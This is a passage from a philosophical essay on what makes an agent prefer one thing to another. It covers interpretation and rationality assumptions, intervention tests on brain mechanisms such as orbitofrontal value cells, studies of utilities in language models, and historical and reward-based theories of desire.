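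In the model, the agent interprets menu S as the set I(S) and recommends the best option in I(S) according to a strict preference ordering. An observer sees only the menus and the recommendations. How much she can learn about the ordering depends on what she may assume about I.

If she assumes only that every recommendation comes from the menu, she learns nothing about the agent's preferences. Whatever the agent recommended, it may have interpreted each menu as containing only that option. Its preference ordering would then make no difference to its recommendations, just as the reward makes no difference in the fourth row of Tom's table.

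A different assumption, monotonicity, is that if S is part of T, then I(S) is part of I(T). Suppose the agent recommends tea from a small menu and coffee from a larger menu that includes everything on the small one. Tea was in its interpretation of the small menu, so tea was also in its interpretation of the larger one, and the agent must rank coffee above tea. Kops and Tsakas prove that such comparisons, and whatever follows from them by transitivity, are all the observer can learn. If the agent misreads "water" as "tea" every time, it never recommends water, so it could rank water anywhere, even first, and every recommendation could still suit Ruth perfectly.

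Double monotonicity adds the converse, that I(S) is part of I(T) only if S is part of T. The agent's only possible error is then to relabel the options, for example by consistently reading "coffee" as "tea", "tea" as "water" and "water" as "coffee". The observer can work out the relabelling from menus with a single item and then the whole ordering from menus with two items, even though the agent sometimes recommends things that aren't on the menu. She can also recover the whole ordering if she assumes ordinary monotonicity and that the agent interprets each menu as some part of that menu. In that case the agent reads every menu correctly, and its recommendations satisfy the weak axiom.

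In all these results, the agent picks the best option in its interpretation. If we allowed it to pick the worst, the same recommendations would fit the opposite ordering. So Kops and Tsakas can identify the agent's preferences only because their model excludes anti-rational agents.

### Charity, naturalness and structure

People make judgements like "Tom meant to get tea" and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions, beyond simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

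An interpretivist can answer that such assumptions are part of what "preference" means. Lewis's rationalisation constraint excludes the two rows in which Tom takes the lower reward, because a desire to avoid tea gives him no reason to keep ordering it. On this view, Tom has no hidden hatred of tea that we might have missed by being too charitable. Someone who says that Tom wants above all to avoid tea, but has drunk it all his life through incompetence, is no longer using "want" for the state that plays the role of wanting.

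Rationalisation goes too far if we apply it alone, because it favours the second row, in which Tom never makes a mistake and really wants coffee at nine. So we also need constraints on what people want. One is charity about desires, since it would be strange for Tom to have a basic desire for coffee at exactly the time when he is too sleepy to order for himself. Another is naturalness. Lewis argued in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things, and that a good interpretation assigns attitudes about the more natural ones. "Having the taste of tea" is a fairly natural property, but the reward function in the second row is built from "being whatever Tom's policy selects", which is not. Naturalness counts against the made-to-order features from de Jongh and Liu's proof for the same reason.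 But it can't distinguish liking tea from hating tea, because both attitudes concern the same property.

So the constraints work only in combination, and each needs a defence. If Americans and Indians judge the same behaviour by different standards of reasonableness, they may interpret Tom differently, and it isn't clear whose standards would determine what he prefers. For borderline cases, such as the coffee at nine, it may be acceptable to have no definite answer. The more extreme rows are less of a worry, since it is hard to imagine anyone whose standards would favour an interpretation on which Tom fails at everything he tries.

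The remaining reply is that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows only what Tom does. A policy leaves out everything that happens between the situation and the action, but Lewis's method requires states that actually stand in the right causal relations. If Tom's brain contains a state that responds to news about the taste of tea and changes his orders to match, the fourth row is false of him, although it predicts his behaviour perfectly. Finding such a state would not immediately show whether he likes tea. Researchers who found a signal that rises just before he orders tea could describe him as seeking what the signal stands for or as failing to avoid it. They would have to find out what else the signal does to choose between these descriptions, such as whether it makes him more likely to repeat whatever he has just done.

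## Preferences as mechanisms inside the agent

If researchers found a signal in Tom's brain that rises just before he orders tea, they would learn more by raising it than by watching it. Suppose they raise it with a weak electric current at nine in the morning, when he would otherwise copy Ruth, and he orders tea. If the signal also represents the taste of tea, they have found something inside Tom that makes the taste control his choice.

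On the mechanism view, to have a preference is to have an internal structure that represents an outcome and steers the agent towards it. Lewis left it to science to find out what plays the role of a preference, but a mechanism theorist thinks the real explanation begins only with what science finds. The difference between Ruth and Tom is that she has a structure that represents the taste of coffee and steers her towards it, while he has one that steers him towards tea.

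### A test by intervention

On this view, a structure in Ruth grounds her preference for the taste of coffee only if two things are true of it:

- It represents the taste, so its state depends on whether an option has that taste, whatever else the option is like.
- If we change its state and leave the options alone, her choices change in the way we would predict from what it represents.

Suppose the candidate for Ruth's preference for coffee over tea is a group of neurons that fires more when coffee is on offer, whatever cup or glass it comes in. If we damped the firing, Ruth should take tea more often and be more willing to trade a 50% chance of coffee for a 50% chance of tea, but she should still choose her usual seat by the window. We need the predictions about the gamble and the seat because a waiter who forced her hand onto the tea would also change what she gets, but not her preference.

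Correlation with choice is not enough to identify a preference. Ruth's mouth waters, her eyes go to the coffee, and her arm muscles get ready to reach for it, but all of these could rise and fall with her choices without helping to produce them. Similarly, a speedometer tracks a car's speed almost perfectly, but pushing the needle doesn't make the car go faster.

The test can also separate agents who make all the same choices. *Behavior versus structure*, a short note from research on the theory of agents, gives the example of sorting algorithms. Quicksort and bubblesort put any list into the same order by different steps, so if we interrupted both halfway and swapped two items, they could then behave differently. The note adds that such differences matter in practice because we have only seen a system respond to some inputs, and its structure determines what it will do with the rest.

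### Does agent-like behaviour require agent-like structure?

Looking inside an agent is difficult, and it would be unnecessary if everything that behaves like an agent had an agent-like structure. Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*, a reference page on the discussion that followed, describes this architecture as usually involving some kind of search. In Garrabrant's rough sketch, it has a model of the world and a goal, and it searches possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

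The obvious counterexample is a giant lookup table that lists an action for every possible history of observations. The system finds the row that matches its history and takes the action listed there. Such a table could match everything Ruth would ever do without containing a model, a goal or a search. It is logically possible, though it would be absurdly large. If the system observed only a 0 or a 1 at each step, the table would need 1,024 rows for histories of ten steps, and for histories of 300 steps it would need more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe.

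Garrabrant replied that somebody has to find the table. Vastly more tables do nothing sensible than behave like Ruth, and perhaps the only way to find a good one is to search with an agent-like architecture. Someone could instead write a short program that prints every possible table, but then it might take an agent to point to the right one. His longer conjecture is therefore that agent-like architecture must appear in at least one of three places: the program, its causal history, or the process that brought it to our attention.

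Garrabrant and a commenter discussed a harder case, the Sphex wasp, which always responds to the same stimulus in the same way. One could deny that the wasp is an agent, or call it part of a larger agent that includes the evolution of its ancestors. Garrabrant wanted his definition to be general enough to include evolution, though he suspected that evolution alone might not get much beyond behaviour like the wasp's.

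This reply may save the conjecture, but it doesn't help us find what grounds Ruth's preference. If the agent-like structure can be in a system's history, we can't infer from Ruth's behaviour that she contains it now. A table copied from Ruth would have an agent in its past, just as her preference has her grandmother's Sundays in its past.

The table also fails the intervention test. If we changed one row, the system would order tea after one particular history and coffee after all the others. To make it prefer tea in general, we would have to edit an enormous number of rows, because nothing in the table represents the taste of coffee across cases. So the mechanism theorist can say that the table has no preference for the taste, while a behaviourist would have to say that it has one, because it orders exactly what Ruth orders.

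Garrabrant thought his question, whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture, was not yet well specified because nobody had defined "agent-like" for either. Defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the answer trivially yes.

In 2024 Alex Altair tried to formulate the question mathematically. In his setting, a policy (anything that turns observations into actions) exchanges signals with an environment, one step at a time. We run the policy in many environments and discard it unless it does well across them. The environments have to vary, because a simple rule can be enough to do well in a narrow class of them. For example, "keep to the left-hand wall" solves any maze without loops.

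Altair also excludes lookup tables by discarding any policy whose shortest description is longer than n. A table's description grows exponentially with time, so it exceeds n in a long enough run unless the table can be compressed, and a compressed table has some structure of its own. The limit n must be large enough to include at least one real agent, or no policy that performs well will remain.

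Let struct(π) measure how agent-like the inside of policy π is, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. Altair would like to find a function ε such that every surviving policy satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

where t is the length of the run and δ is how far the policy may fall short of ideal performance. He hopes that ε shrinks towards zero as the runs get longer and the performance gets closer to ideal. Someone could then work out the least amount of agent structure a system must contain from its size, its running time and its score.

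Altair says this is not a theorem, or even a conjecture, because he has not defined most of its terms. Nobody knows how to calculate struct(π). Some short policies might perform perfectly and have no agent structure at all, and he would find that result just as exciting as a proof.

A proof would still not settle much about Ruth. It would apply to systems that do nearly as well as possible in a wide range of environments, and ordering coffee every morning doesn't show that Ruth is one of them. It would also imply only that such a system represents its values in some way, so we would still have to look inside the system to find out whether taste was one of those values.

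### Neurons that track the value of juice

Neuroscientists have looked for preferences in the brain, most famously in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. This work began with Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*. They recorded from neurons while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey chooses one drop of juice A about as often as two drops of juice B, then A is worth twice as much to it, drop for drop. This gives the researchers a common scale for comparing every offer.

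Shi (2021), in *Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices*, describes the three kinds of neuron they found:

| Kind of cell | What its firing tracks |
|---|---|
| Offer value | the value of one of the juices on offer |
| Chosen juice | which juice the monkey chooses |
| Chosen value | the value of whatever it chooses |

The offer value cells look like the inputs to a decision and the chosen juice cells like its output, so the decision may take place in this region.

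In a second study, the monkeys chose among three juices, offered two at a time. Many neurons responded to a juice in the same way whatever the alternative was. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) illustrates the result with a restaurant menu, where such a neuron would respond the same way to steak whether the other dish was salmon or lobster. Responses like these could explain why preferences are transitive. If each option gets a number that doesn't depend on the alternatives, and the agent takes the option with the highest number, her choices can't go in a circle.

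In other ways, the cells' responses depend on what is on offer. When the range of values widens, each cell spreads the same range of firing rates over it, so a given firing rate can stand for different values on different days. When researchers replace both juices with new ones, a cell that responded to the value of one of the old juices starts responding to the value of one of the new ones. So no particular cell permanently represents how much a monkey likes grape juice.

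Shi gives several reasons why these recordings don't show that the cells produce the choice. The signals could reflect the monkey's motivation or guide some other behaviour, or another part of the brain could compute the values and send copies to these cells. The inference may also be circular, because the researchers calculate the values from the choices, so a signal that tracks those values is bound to track choice too.

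### Shifting a monkey's choices

In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested whether cells in the orbitofrontal cortex affect choices by running electric current through the region while rhesus monkeys were choosing.

In one experiment, the monkeys saw two offers one after the other, such as two drops of grape juice and then six drops of peppermint tea. On about half the trials, the researchers applied a strong current (at least 100 microamps) during one of the offers. When they applied it during the first offer (29 sessions), the monkeys' choices shifted towards the second. When they applied it during the second offer (25 sessions), choices shifted towards the first and also became more erratic. The natural reading is that the current disrupted the valuation of whichever offer was on the screen, and that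 during the second offer it also disrupted the comparison. The effects were weaker at lower currents and absent at 25 microamps.

This meets only part of the intervention test, because a severe enough disruption to almost any working part of the brain will probably disturb behaviour. We also need an intervention that makes the monkey choose a particular juice more often, for a reason we can state in advance.

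That is difficult because the cells for the two juices are mixed together, so a current can't reach one group without the other. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues solved this by using the fact that the cells adjust their firing to the range of values on offer. Suppose the offers of juice A range in value from 0 to 10 and those of juice B from 0 to 5, and each group of cells uses its full range of firing rates. A current that raises all the firing by a tenth of that range then adds 1 to the apparent value of A, but only 0.5 to that of B. So a weak current applied equally to both groups should push the monkey towards the juice with the wider range of values.

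They tested this by applying a 50-microamp current while both offers were on the screen. The difference in range predicted the direction of the shift in both monkeys (correlations of 0.53 and 0.29). They sometimes ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and electrode position, changing only which juice had the wider range. The monkeys also responded faster under stimulation, as they normally do when the offers are better.

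The correlations are modest, and the second monkey's accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between sessions. But these results are much better evidence than the recordings, because it is hard to see why the effect would depend on the range of values unless the cells' firing represents value and influences the choice. They also reduce the risk of circularity, because the researchers predicted shifts in choice that they had not used to calculate the values.

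Later studies support a role for this region in choice, though they don't all find the same effect. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak stimulation could disrupt the comparison between offers without changing the offer values. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off the corresponding area in mice, whose preferences between juices then changed erratically. In humans, Skular, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromodulation of risk preferences encoded in human orbitofrontal cortex activity*, found that slow rhythms in the region reflected stable differences in how people felt about risk, and that stimulation made people more cautious. The human study comes closest to the case of Ruth and Tom, because it concerns how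 people who face the same options differ.

The stimulation studies concern the step from value to choice, but the control claim also covers the step from taste to value. In older experiments on that step, researchers let an animal eat its fill of one food, or made the food taste bitter, and then offered the animal a choice. A normal animal chooses that food less often, but an animal with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex adjusts its choices less. So the region seems to help connect what a food is currently like with whether the animal chooses it.

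### Choosing without a value signal

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally assigns values to options. By "value" they mean a single number on a common scale. An option's value doesn't depend on the alternatives, and the brain could use it to compare an orange with a car. They accept that the brain can calculate such numbers when it has to, but think it usually chooses in other ways.

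Someone choosing between two flats, for example, could go down a list of criteria, as Alice did with houses, without giving either flat an overall score. In experiments where people uncover information about options piece by piece, they tend to compare the options one attribute at a time, which fits this method better than scoring each option in turn.

Hayden and Niv also describe how a swarm of bees chooses a new home. Sites differ in about twenty ways that matter, such as size and shelter from the wind, but a scout usually checks only three or four of them, and does so badly. She then signals to the others how good the site seemed. The sites compete for supporters, and a site that is ahead attracts still more. Each scout's signal correlates weakly with the site's overall value, so a researcher who recorded the signals might mistake them for the swarm's value signal, although no bee has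 worked out the value of any site.

The recordings from monkeys could mislead us in a similar way. In an early study, cells responded weakly to juice B when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse, which suggests that they tracked the result of a comparison rather than a value used to make it. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that a later study found cells whose responses did not depend on the alternative, but say that most studies have found that responses do. They also point out that experiments usually involve only a few juices. Cells that merely identified the juices would respond differently to each, and with so few juices, some cells would by chance fire most for the best and least for the worst.

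A stricter test has been proposed. If the cells represent amounts of value, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should produce the same activity as a single offer of 0.10 ml, even if the monkey has never seen the combination before. Apparently nobody had tried this test when it was proposed.

Even a signal that passed would face what they call the neuroeconomic relativity problem. To show that a neuron tracks value and not just preference, we would have to find cases where the two differ. But we measure value by preference, so we have no independent way to recognise such a case.

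They propose instead that animals often learn directly what to do. Suppose four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. In one standard learning model, an animal that tries them repeatedly could end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so that it always takes the third action. No other habit would earn it more juice, but nobody could work out from those tendencies that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

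An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in 2015 suggests that people learn in roughly this way. Participants learned which of two options rewarded them more often and, separately, which of two others punished them less often. When they later had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to choose the punishing one. This makes no sense if they had learned what each option was worth, since the first sometimes rewarded them and the second could only punish them. But we would expect it if they had learned to choose one member of each pair and avoid the other.

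The 2020 stimulation study counters the suspicion that the signals in monkeys are only a by-product of choice, but it doesn't show that brains use the same kind of signal outside a laboratory task with two juices. In *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) point out that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly. They favour the idea that it represents the structure of a task or environment, which an animal can use to predict outcomes, including their value.

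A mechanism theorist can accept most of this, because she doesn't need a common value signal. If Ruth compares drinks by taste first and price second, then whatever carries out the taste comparison is part of the mechanism, and we could test this by making her compare prices first. But if Ruth has only learned to say "coffee" at nine o'clock, she can order without representing its taste, in which case taste doesn't control her choice. To find out, we could make coffee taste bitter to her at home for a week, then see what she orders at the café. If she orders coffee as usual, she is probably acting from habit.

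### Utilities in language models

Large language models are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can read and change every number inside them. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked whether such models have coherent values or merely repeat opinions from their training. They had models choose between pairs of described outcomes and tested whether the choices fit a single utility function.

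A model may choose differently when asked the same question twice, so they treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the model should choose A about 84% of the time.

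Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models made more coherent choices. They also trained simple probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and these worked better in larger models. When they retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its choices became less politically biased, including in scenarios outside the retraining.

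The probes have the same weakness as the recordings from monkeys, because information can be present in a system without driving what it does. The retraining was an intervention, and it showed that the model's choices could change. But retraining can alter a model in many places at once, so it didn't show that the activity picked out by the probes had been producing the model's choices. A test comparable to the stimulation study would increase that activity for one outcome, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the model then chose that outcome more often.

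There is also evidence that models' preferences depend heavily on how researchers ask about them. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the principles that models endorse in general with the choices they make in particular cases. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and put each one to the models in ten different wordings. They then presented specific scenarios and measured how far the probability of following the principle moved:

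D = |P(principle, given the scenario) − P(principle)|

The average change was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete reversal). For GPT-4.1, the change on individual questions ranged from 0.06 to 1. Gu and colleagues conclude that a minor change in a prompt can often reverse a model's choice.

Some of these gaps may not be inconsistencies in preference. One general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model played Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and chose which of two women he liked. A model could sensibly answer the first about people in general and the second about Peter without revealing any preference of its own. In another pair of scenarios, a car could save five pedestrians by hitting one person in one case and two in the other. Someone who would swerve in only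 one case has a reason to, just as Erna had a reason to leave the last apple.

The two studies don't contradict each other, since a model could be consistent across thousands of answers to one kind of question and behave differently when the question takes another form. But that would count against the claim that the fitted utilities are the model's preferences. If a structure controls the answers to "which outcome would you prefer?" but has no influence on how the model acts, it is at most part of what grounds the model's preferences. Newer models have also surpassed the ones used in both studies.

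### Acting by completing a pattern

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) proposes an account of how people and machines act that does not use stored utilities. It models a person as having something like a language model in her brain, which in effect predicts the answer to the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" That prediction then becomes her action.

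In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on the table. Her memory supplies the facts that she is hungry and likes apples. The network completes the pattern with "Alice eats the apple", and she eats it. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save him the apple, the likely completion is that she eats the banana. If the choice is between an apple and a plate, she doesn't need a memory to avoid eating the plate, because the network has already learned what plates are for.

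Nothing in this process calculates a utility or consults an ordering. Alice can still reason like an economist, listing her options and asking which has the highest expected value, but Leibo and colleagues regard this as one more pattern that people learn to follow when it seems appropriate. They accept that incentives affect behaviour, but say that their theory explains the same effects more simply. They also say that it lets tastes emerge from experience and culture, whereas other theories have to specify them in advance.

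Alice's memory that she likes to eat apples is very like a preference, though. It represents a feature of one option, and if we replaced it with a memory that she likes bananas, she would probably eat the banana, so the memory passes the intervention test. According to the theory, Alice has no number or ordering in her head, but she still has a mechanism there. After she repeats an experience often enough, the pattern moves from her memory into the network, where it would be harder to find but might still be possible to change.

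Leibo and colleagues also assume that adults who share a language and culture have nearly the same network, so they usually attribute differences between such people to their memories. Ruth and Tom would then differ in what they remember. That is plausible for a preference about how to dress for a funeral, but less so for a taste. On this account, Ruth would stop liking coffee if she forgot ever drinking it, unless the pattern had already moved into her network, and it would be surprising if forgetting had that effect.

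The theory challenges the mechanism view in a different way, by casting doubt on what people say about their preferences. Leibo and colleagues think people often work out their own desires by finding a plausible reason for what they have just done. They cite patients in whom surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. When the right half prompts an action, the left half, which controls speech, produces a confident but invented explanation. If Ruth's remark about the taste is a completed pattern too, it is weak evidence about what controls her orders, and we would do better to rely on interventions.

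The claim that this theory is simpler is hard to assess. It needs no list of utilities, but it does need a network that has learned most of a culture, and nobody could write down what such a network has learned. The theory is also designed to explain social norms. The monkeys that traded off grape juice against peppermint tea had no language, and stimulating their neurons shifted their choices in the direction researchers had predicted from a theory of value. Pattern completion might also explain that shift, but nobody would have predicted it from the idea that we do what people like us do.

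### What a mechanism does not explain

Suppose neuroscientists find the cells in Ruth's brain that respond to the taste of coffee, fully trace their effect on her choices, and can make her order tea by reducing their activity. Someone could still object that this explains how the taste controls her choice, but not why that counts as preferring.

The intervention test alone can't answer this objection, because it is too easy to pass. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. The strip represents the temperature, and anyone who bends it by hand will turn the heating on, as we would predict. The reflex that makes Ruth blink when something flies at her face would also pass, but few people would say that she blinks because of a preference.

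To exclude such cases, we have to say what else a preference does, such as combining with beliefs, competing with other preferences and guiding plans. This is the role Lewis and Guala described, so we need the role view to know which mechanisms to look for. But without mechanisms, the role view can't distinguish Ruth from a lookup table that gives all the same orders.

We also need the role because a single intervention can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational agents. If damping a signal makes Ruth order less coffee, the signal might represent how good coffee is or, if she always pursues the worst option, how bad it is. The monkeys' faster responses under stimulation fit the ordinary description better, given what we already believe about how animals respond to things they like, but that belief comes from our general theory of agents rather than from the stimulation experiment.

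The mechanism view also needs a fuller account of how preferences last. When Ruth is asleep, no cells are signalling the value of an offer, but she still prefers coffee. And since a cell can switch from one juice to another when the menu changes, a monkey's lasting preference for grape juice can't consist in the activity of particular cells. It has to consist in something that persists and produces the right signal when the juice appears, presumably the strengths of many connections in the brain. If we could describe those connections in Ruth and in Tom, we would know what makes coffee raise the signal in her and tea raise it in him, but not why their brains came to be connected differently.

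## Evolution, learning and reward as the source of preferences

Brains get their connections from evolution and learning, so the difference between Ruth and Tom may lie in their histories. Perhaps Ruth's first coffees were sweet and milky and she drank them with her grandmother, while Tom's came from a machine at school. On the historical view, a feature controls an agent's preference because evolution favoured ancestors who responded to it, or because responding to it brought the agent rewards.

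We can give this explanation without saying that taste matters to Ruth because she values it. A biologist can count an animal's offspring, and a psychologist can record that a rat pressed a lever more often after pressing it brought food, without either of them saying what the animal prefers. The account would become circular again if we defined a reward as something the agent wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets the same condition for biological functions, which can't depend on anyone's thoughts or desires if they are to explain what thoughts and desires are about. A thermostat's metal strip has the function of indicating temperature only because an engineer wanted it to, so a thermostat can't serve as a basic example.

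Few people would deny that Ruth's past caused her present preference. Some philosophers go further and claim that her past is part of what the preference is. If they are right, someone with an identical brain but a different past could have a different preference, or none.

### Triggering and structuring causes

In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, the philosopher Fred Dretske (2004) distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are its structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse has that effect.

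Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the distinction with a friend's garage door that opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The heat bends a strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. We could trace every step and still wonder why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the friend wanted to cool the house, let the dog out, or play a joke.

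Dretske's main example is a rat that learns to press a lever. Let F be the light in its cage being on, C an internal state that occurs when the light is on, and M the movement that presses the lever.

1. At first, the light produces C, but C does not cause M.
2. Sooner or later the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives. Pressing it in the dark brings nothing.
3. After enough repetitions, C comes to cause M.
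4. From then on, the light triggers C, and C triggers M.

The question "Why did the rat press the lever?" has two good answers. The light came on, and pressing the lever when the light was on had brought food in the past. Dretske says that an internal state of the rat, C, gained control of the movement, M, because C indicates the light. C thereby acquired the function of indicating the light, and this function makes C a representation of it. Lockery and Stich add that a complete account of the neural steps from light to paw would not tell us why one rat presses the lever and its identical twin doesn't, because for that we need to know what happened to each rat.

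Dretske's sketch fits what biologists know about at least one animal. The sea slug *Aplysia* pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Researchers repeatedly activated one of the siphon's sensory neurons while shocking the animal's tail. That neuron then produced a stronger withdrawal, but a neighbouring neuron not paired with the shock did not. The change took place at the connection between the sensory and motor neurons. This learning was simpler than the rat's, since the shock came whatever the slug did. But in both animals, learning strengthened the effect of one internal state and not others because of what that state indicated.

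In the rat's case, C is more like a belief that the light is on than a preference. The rat wants the food, and its training doesn't explain why food can reinforce anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Dretske held that an animal's desires determine which states of affairs drive its learning. So we have to ask whether the taste of coffee works for Ruth as the light does for the rat, or as the food does. If the taste only signals something else she wants, such as being alert, her preference for it isn't basic. If the taste itself reinforces what she does, earlier learning or evolution has to explain why.

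According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), many critics thought Dretske had answered the wrong question. He explained why a type of mental state causes one type of movement and not another, but they wanted to know how the state's meaning contributes to each particular movement. Their objection matters less for the control claim, which is about why taste and not some other feature leads to Ruth's orders. But the critics have a point about timing, because Ruth's childhood Sundays can affect this morning's order only through the connections they left in her brain.

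### Millikan on what desires are for

Ruth Millikan gives history a larger role. In her view, biological functions define what desires are, and a thing's function depends on what its ancestors did rather than on what it can do now. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive, and it keeps that function even when disease stops it from pumping. In *Explanation in Biopsychology* (1993), Millikan mentions a rumour that human babies can go into instant hibernation in very cold water. If this has saved enough babies to keep the relevant genes in circulation, it has a function, however rarely babies need it. It has no function if it is only a side effect and has never saved any babies, even though they would react in the same way.

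Ruth's distant ancestors may never have tasted coffee, so it is not obvious how her preference could have a function of this kind. Millikan's definition allows for new cases. Very roughly, Millikan says that an item has the function of doing F if either of these is true:

- It is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did.
- It comes from a device that has the function of doing F and normally does F by producing such items.

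Ducklings illustrate the second condition. They have a mechanism for learning what their mother looks like. In a duckling whose mother is Sabatha, this mechanism produces a memory whose function is to help the duckling recognise Sabatha. If the duckling has no older siblings, perhaps nothing in nature has had that function before. Similarly, a photocopier can have the function of producing a pattern that no photocopier has ever produced. Humans inherit mechanisms that form desires from experience, and Millikan thinks these mechanisms give functions to desires as specific as wanting to visit Paris.

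A desire differs from a belief in the kind of function it has. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations*, compares a list of what to buy with a list of what is in the bag. If the bag doesn't match the shopping list, the shopper should change what is in the bag, but if it doesn't match the inventory, someone should correct the inventory. A desire is like the shopping list, since its function is to get the world to match it.

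One advantage of this account is that it separates desires from other states that lead to action. Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double fault, and who gets so nervous that he serves that way. His belief disposes him to double fault, but that isn't its function, so we needn't say he wants to.

The account also lets us recognise mistakes, which we could not do from Tom's behaviour alone. When Tom mumbles "same for me" and gets coffee, we can say that his desire for tea has failed to perform its function. Millikan expects such failures to be common. Most little fish get eaten by bigger fish, but no part of a little fish has the function of being eaten. If the state that responds to tea in Tom has the function of getting him tea, that counts against the idea that he hates tea and is bad at avoiding it. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof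 doesn't rule out this answer, because their observer knows only Tom's policy and not how he came to have it.

David Papineau, another philosopher who defines desires by their functions, says that a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it. Some desires fit this account poorly. People can want sex without wanting babies, although babies are presumably much of the reason evolution favoured wanting sex. A desire to smoke doesn't seem to have helped anyone's ancestors. Someone might suddenly want to dance around a magnolia tree wearing carrots for horns, a desire that has no history at all. Papineau can reply that we build new desires out of concepts that got their content from older ones. This is plausible for the magnolia tree, but then the agent's concepts, rather than the history of that desire, would partly determine what she wants.

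### Schroeder's reward theory

Timothy Schroeder also connects desire with learning, but his theory is about what an agent's brain does now. In his view, an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. Ruth desires the taste of coffee if tasting it changes the connections in her brain to favour whatever she did to get it. She presumably prefers coffee to tea if the taste of coffee has this effect more strongly.

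Schroeder reached this view by treating desire as a natural kind, which scientists investigate much as they investigate water. He thinks a single structure, the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system, is the common cause of the things we associate with desire, including action, pleasure and some kinds of attention. Carolyn Morillo agrees about the structure but identifies its activity with pleasure, which Schroeder considers one of its effects. Some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the reward system, and rats without a working one still seem to enjoy tastes, which supports Schroeder's reading.

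On Schroeder's theory, a creature could have desires even if it could never move or feel anything, as long as it could represent things and learn in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this will sound outlandish to most people, since nobody learns what a desire is by studying reward-based learning. Schroeder can answer that nobody learned what water was by studying molecules either. But anything that counts as water must still do most of what we expect of water, and a state that could never affect action or feeling would do very little of what we expect of a desire.

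It also matters which state of the reward system we identify with desire. In a version that Schroeder developed with Nomy Arpaly, Ruth desires coffee if her reward system treats it as a reward when she gets it. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) proposes instead that she desires it if the system predicts that it will be rewarding. The two versions could give different results for someone who craves a cigarette every evening but gets no reward from smoking it. Pober's version seems to better explain why she lights it.

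Both versions need an account of reward that doesn't mention desire. In slides on the subject, de Font Reaulx sets out two options. If reward is a signal in the brain and all motivation aims at that signal, then science and love are only ways of getting it, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. If reward is the satisfaction of goals the agent already has, such as seeing her children flourish, this problem doesn't arise, but we can't use reward to explain what it is to have those goals. Schroeder seems able to avoid both problems, because he can identify the signal by what it does to the brain's connections and still say that Ruth wants the taste that sets it off, not the signal.

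### What the frog is snapping at

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and in its natural surroundings it usually catches a fly this way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the function of the frog's visual system gives no definite answer about what the frog is after. We can describe that function as detecting flies or as detecting small dark things, and he argued that if the two always go together, snapping at one is exactly as useful as snapping at the other.

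The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts thump whenever they pump, but only the pumping kept our ancestors alive, so thumping isn't a function of the heart. This rules out side effects, but it doesn't settle the frog's case, because frogs got food by detecting small dark things, so both the detecting and the eating helped produce more frogs.

Millikan thinks the frog's visual state represents frog food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them. Karen Neander thinks it represents something small, dark and moving. A frog's eyes can't detect nutrients, so evolution can't have favoured frogs for an ability to detect them. Papineau thinks there may be no definite answer for a creature without separate beliefs and desires, which seems acceptable for a frog but not for Ruth.

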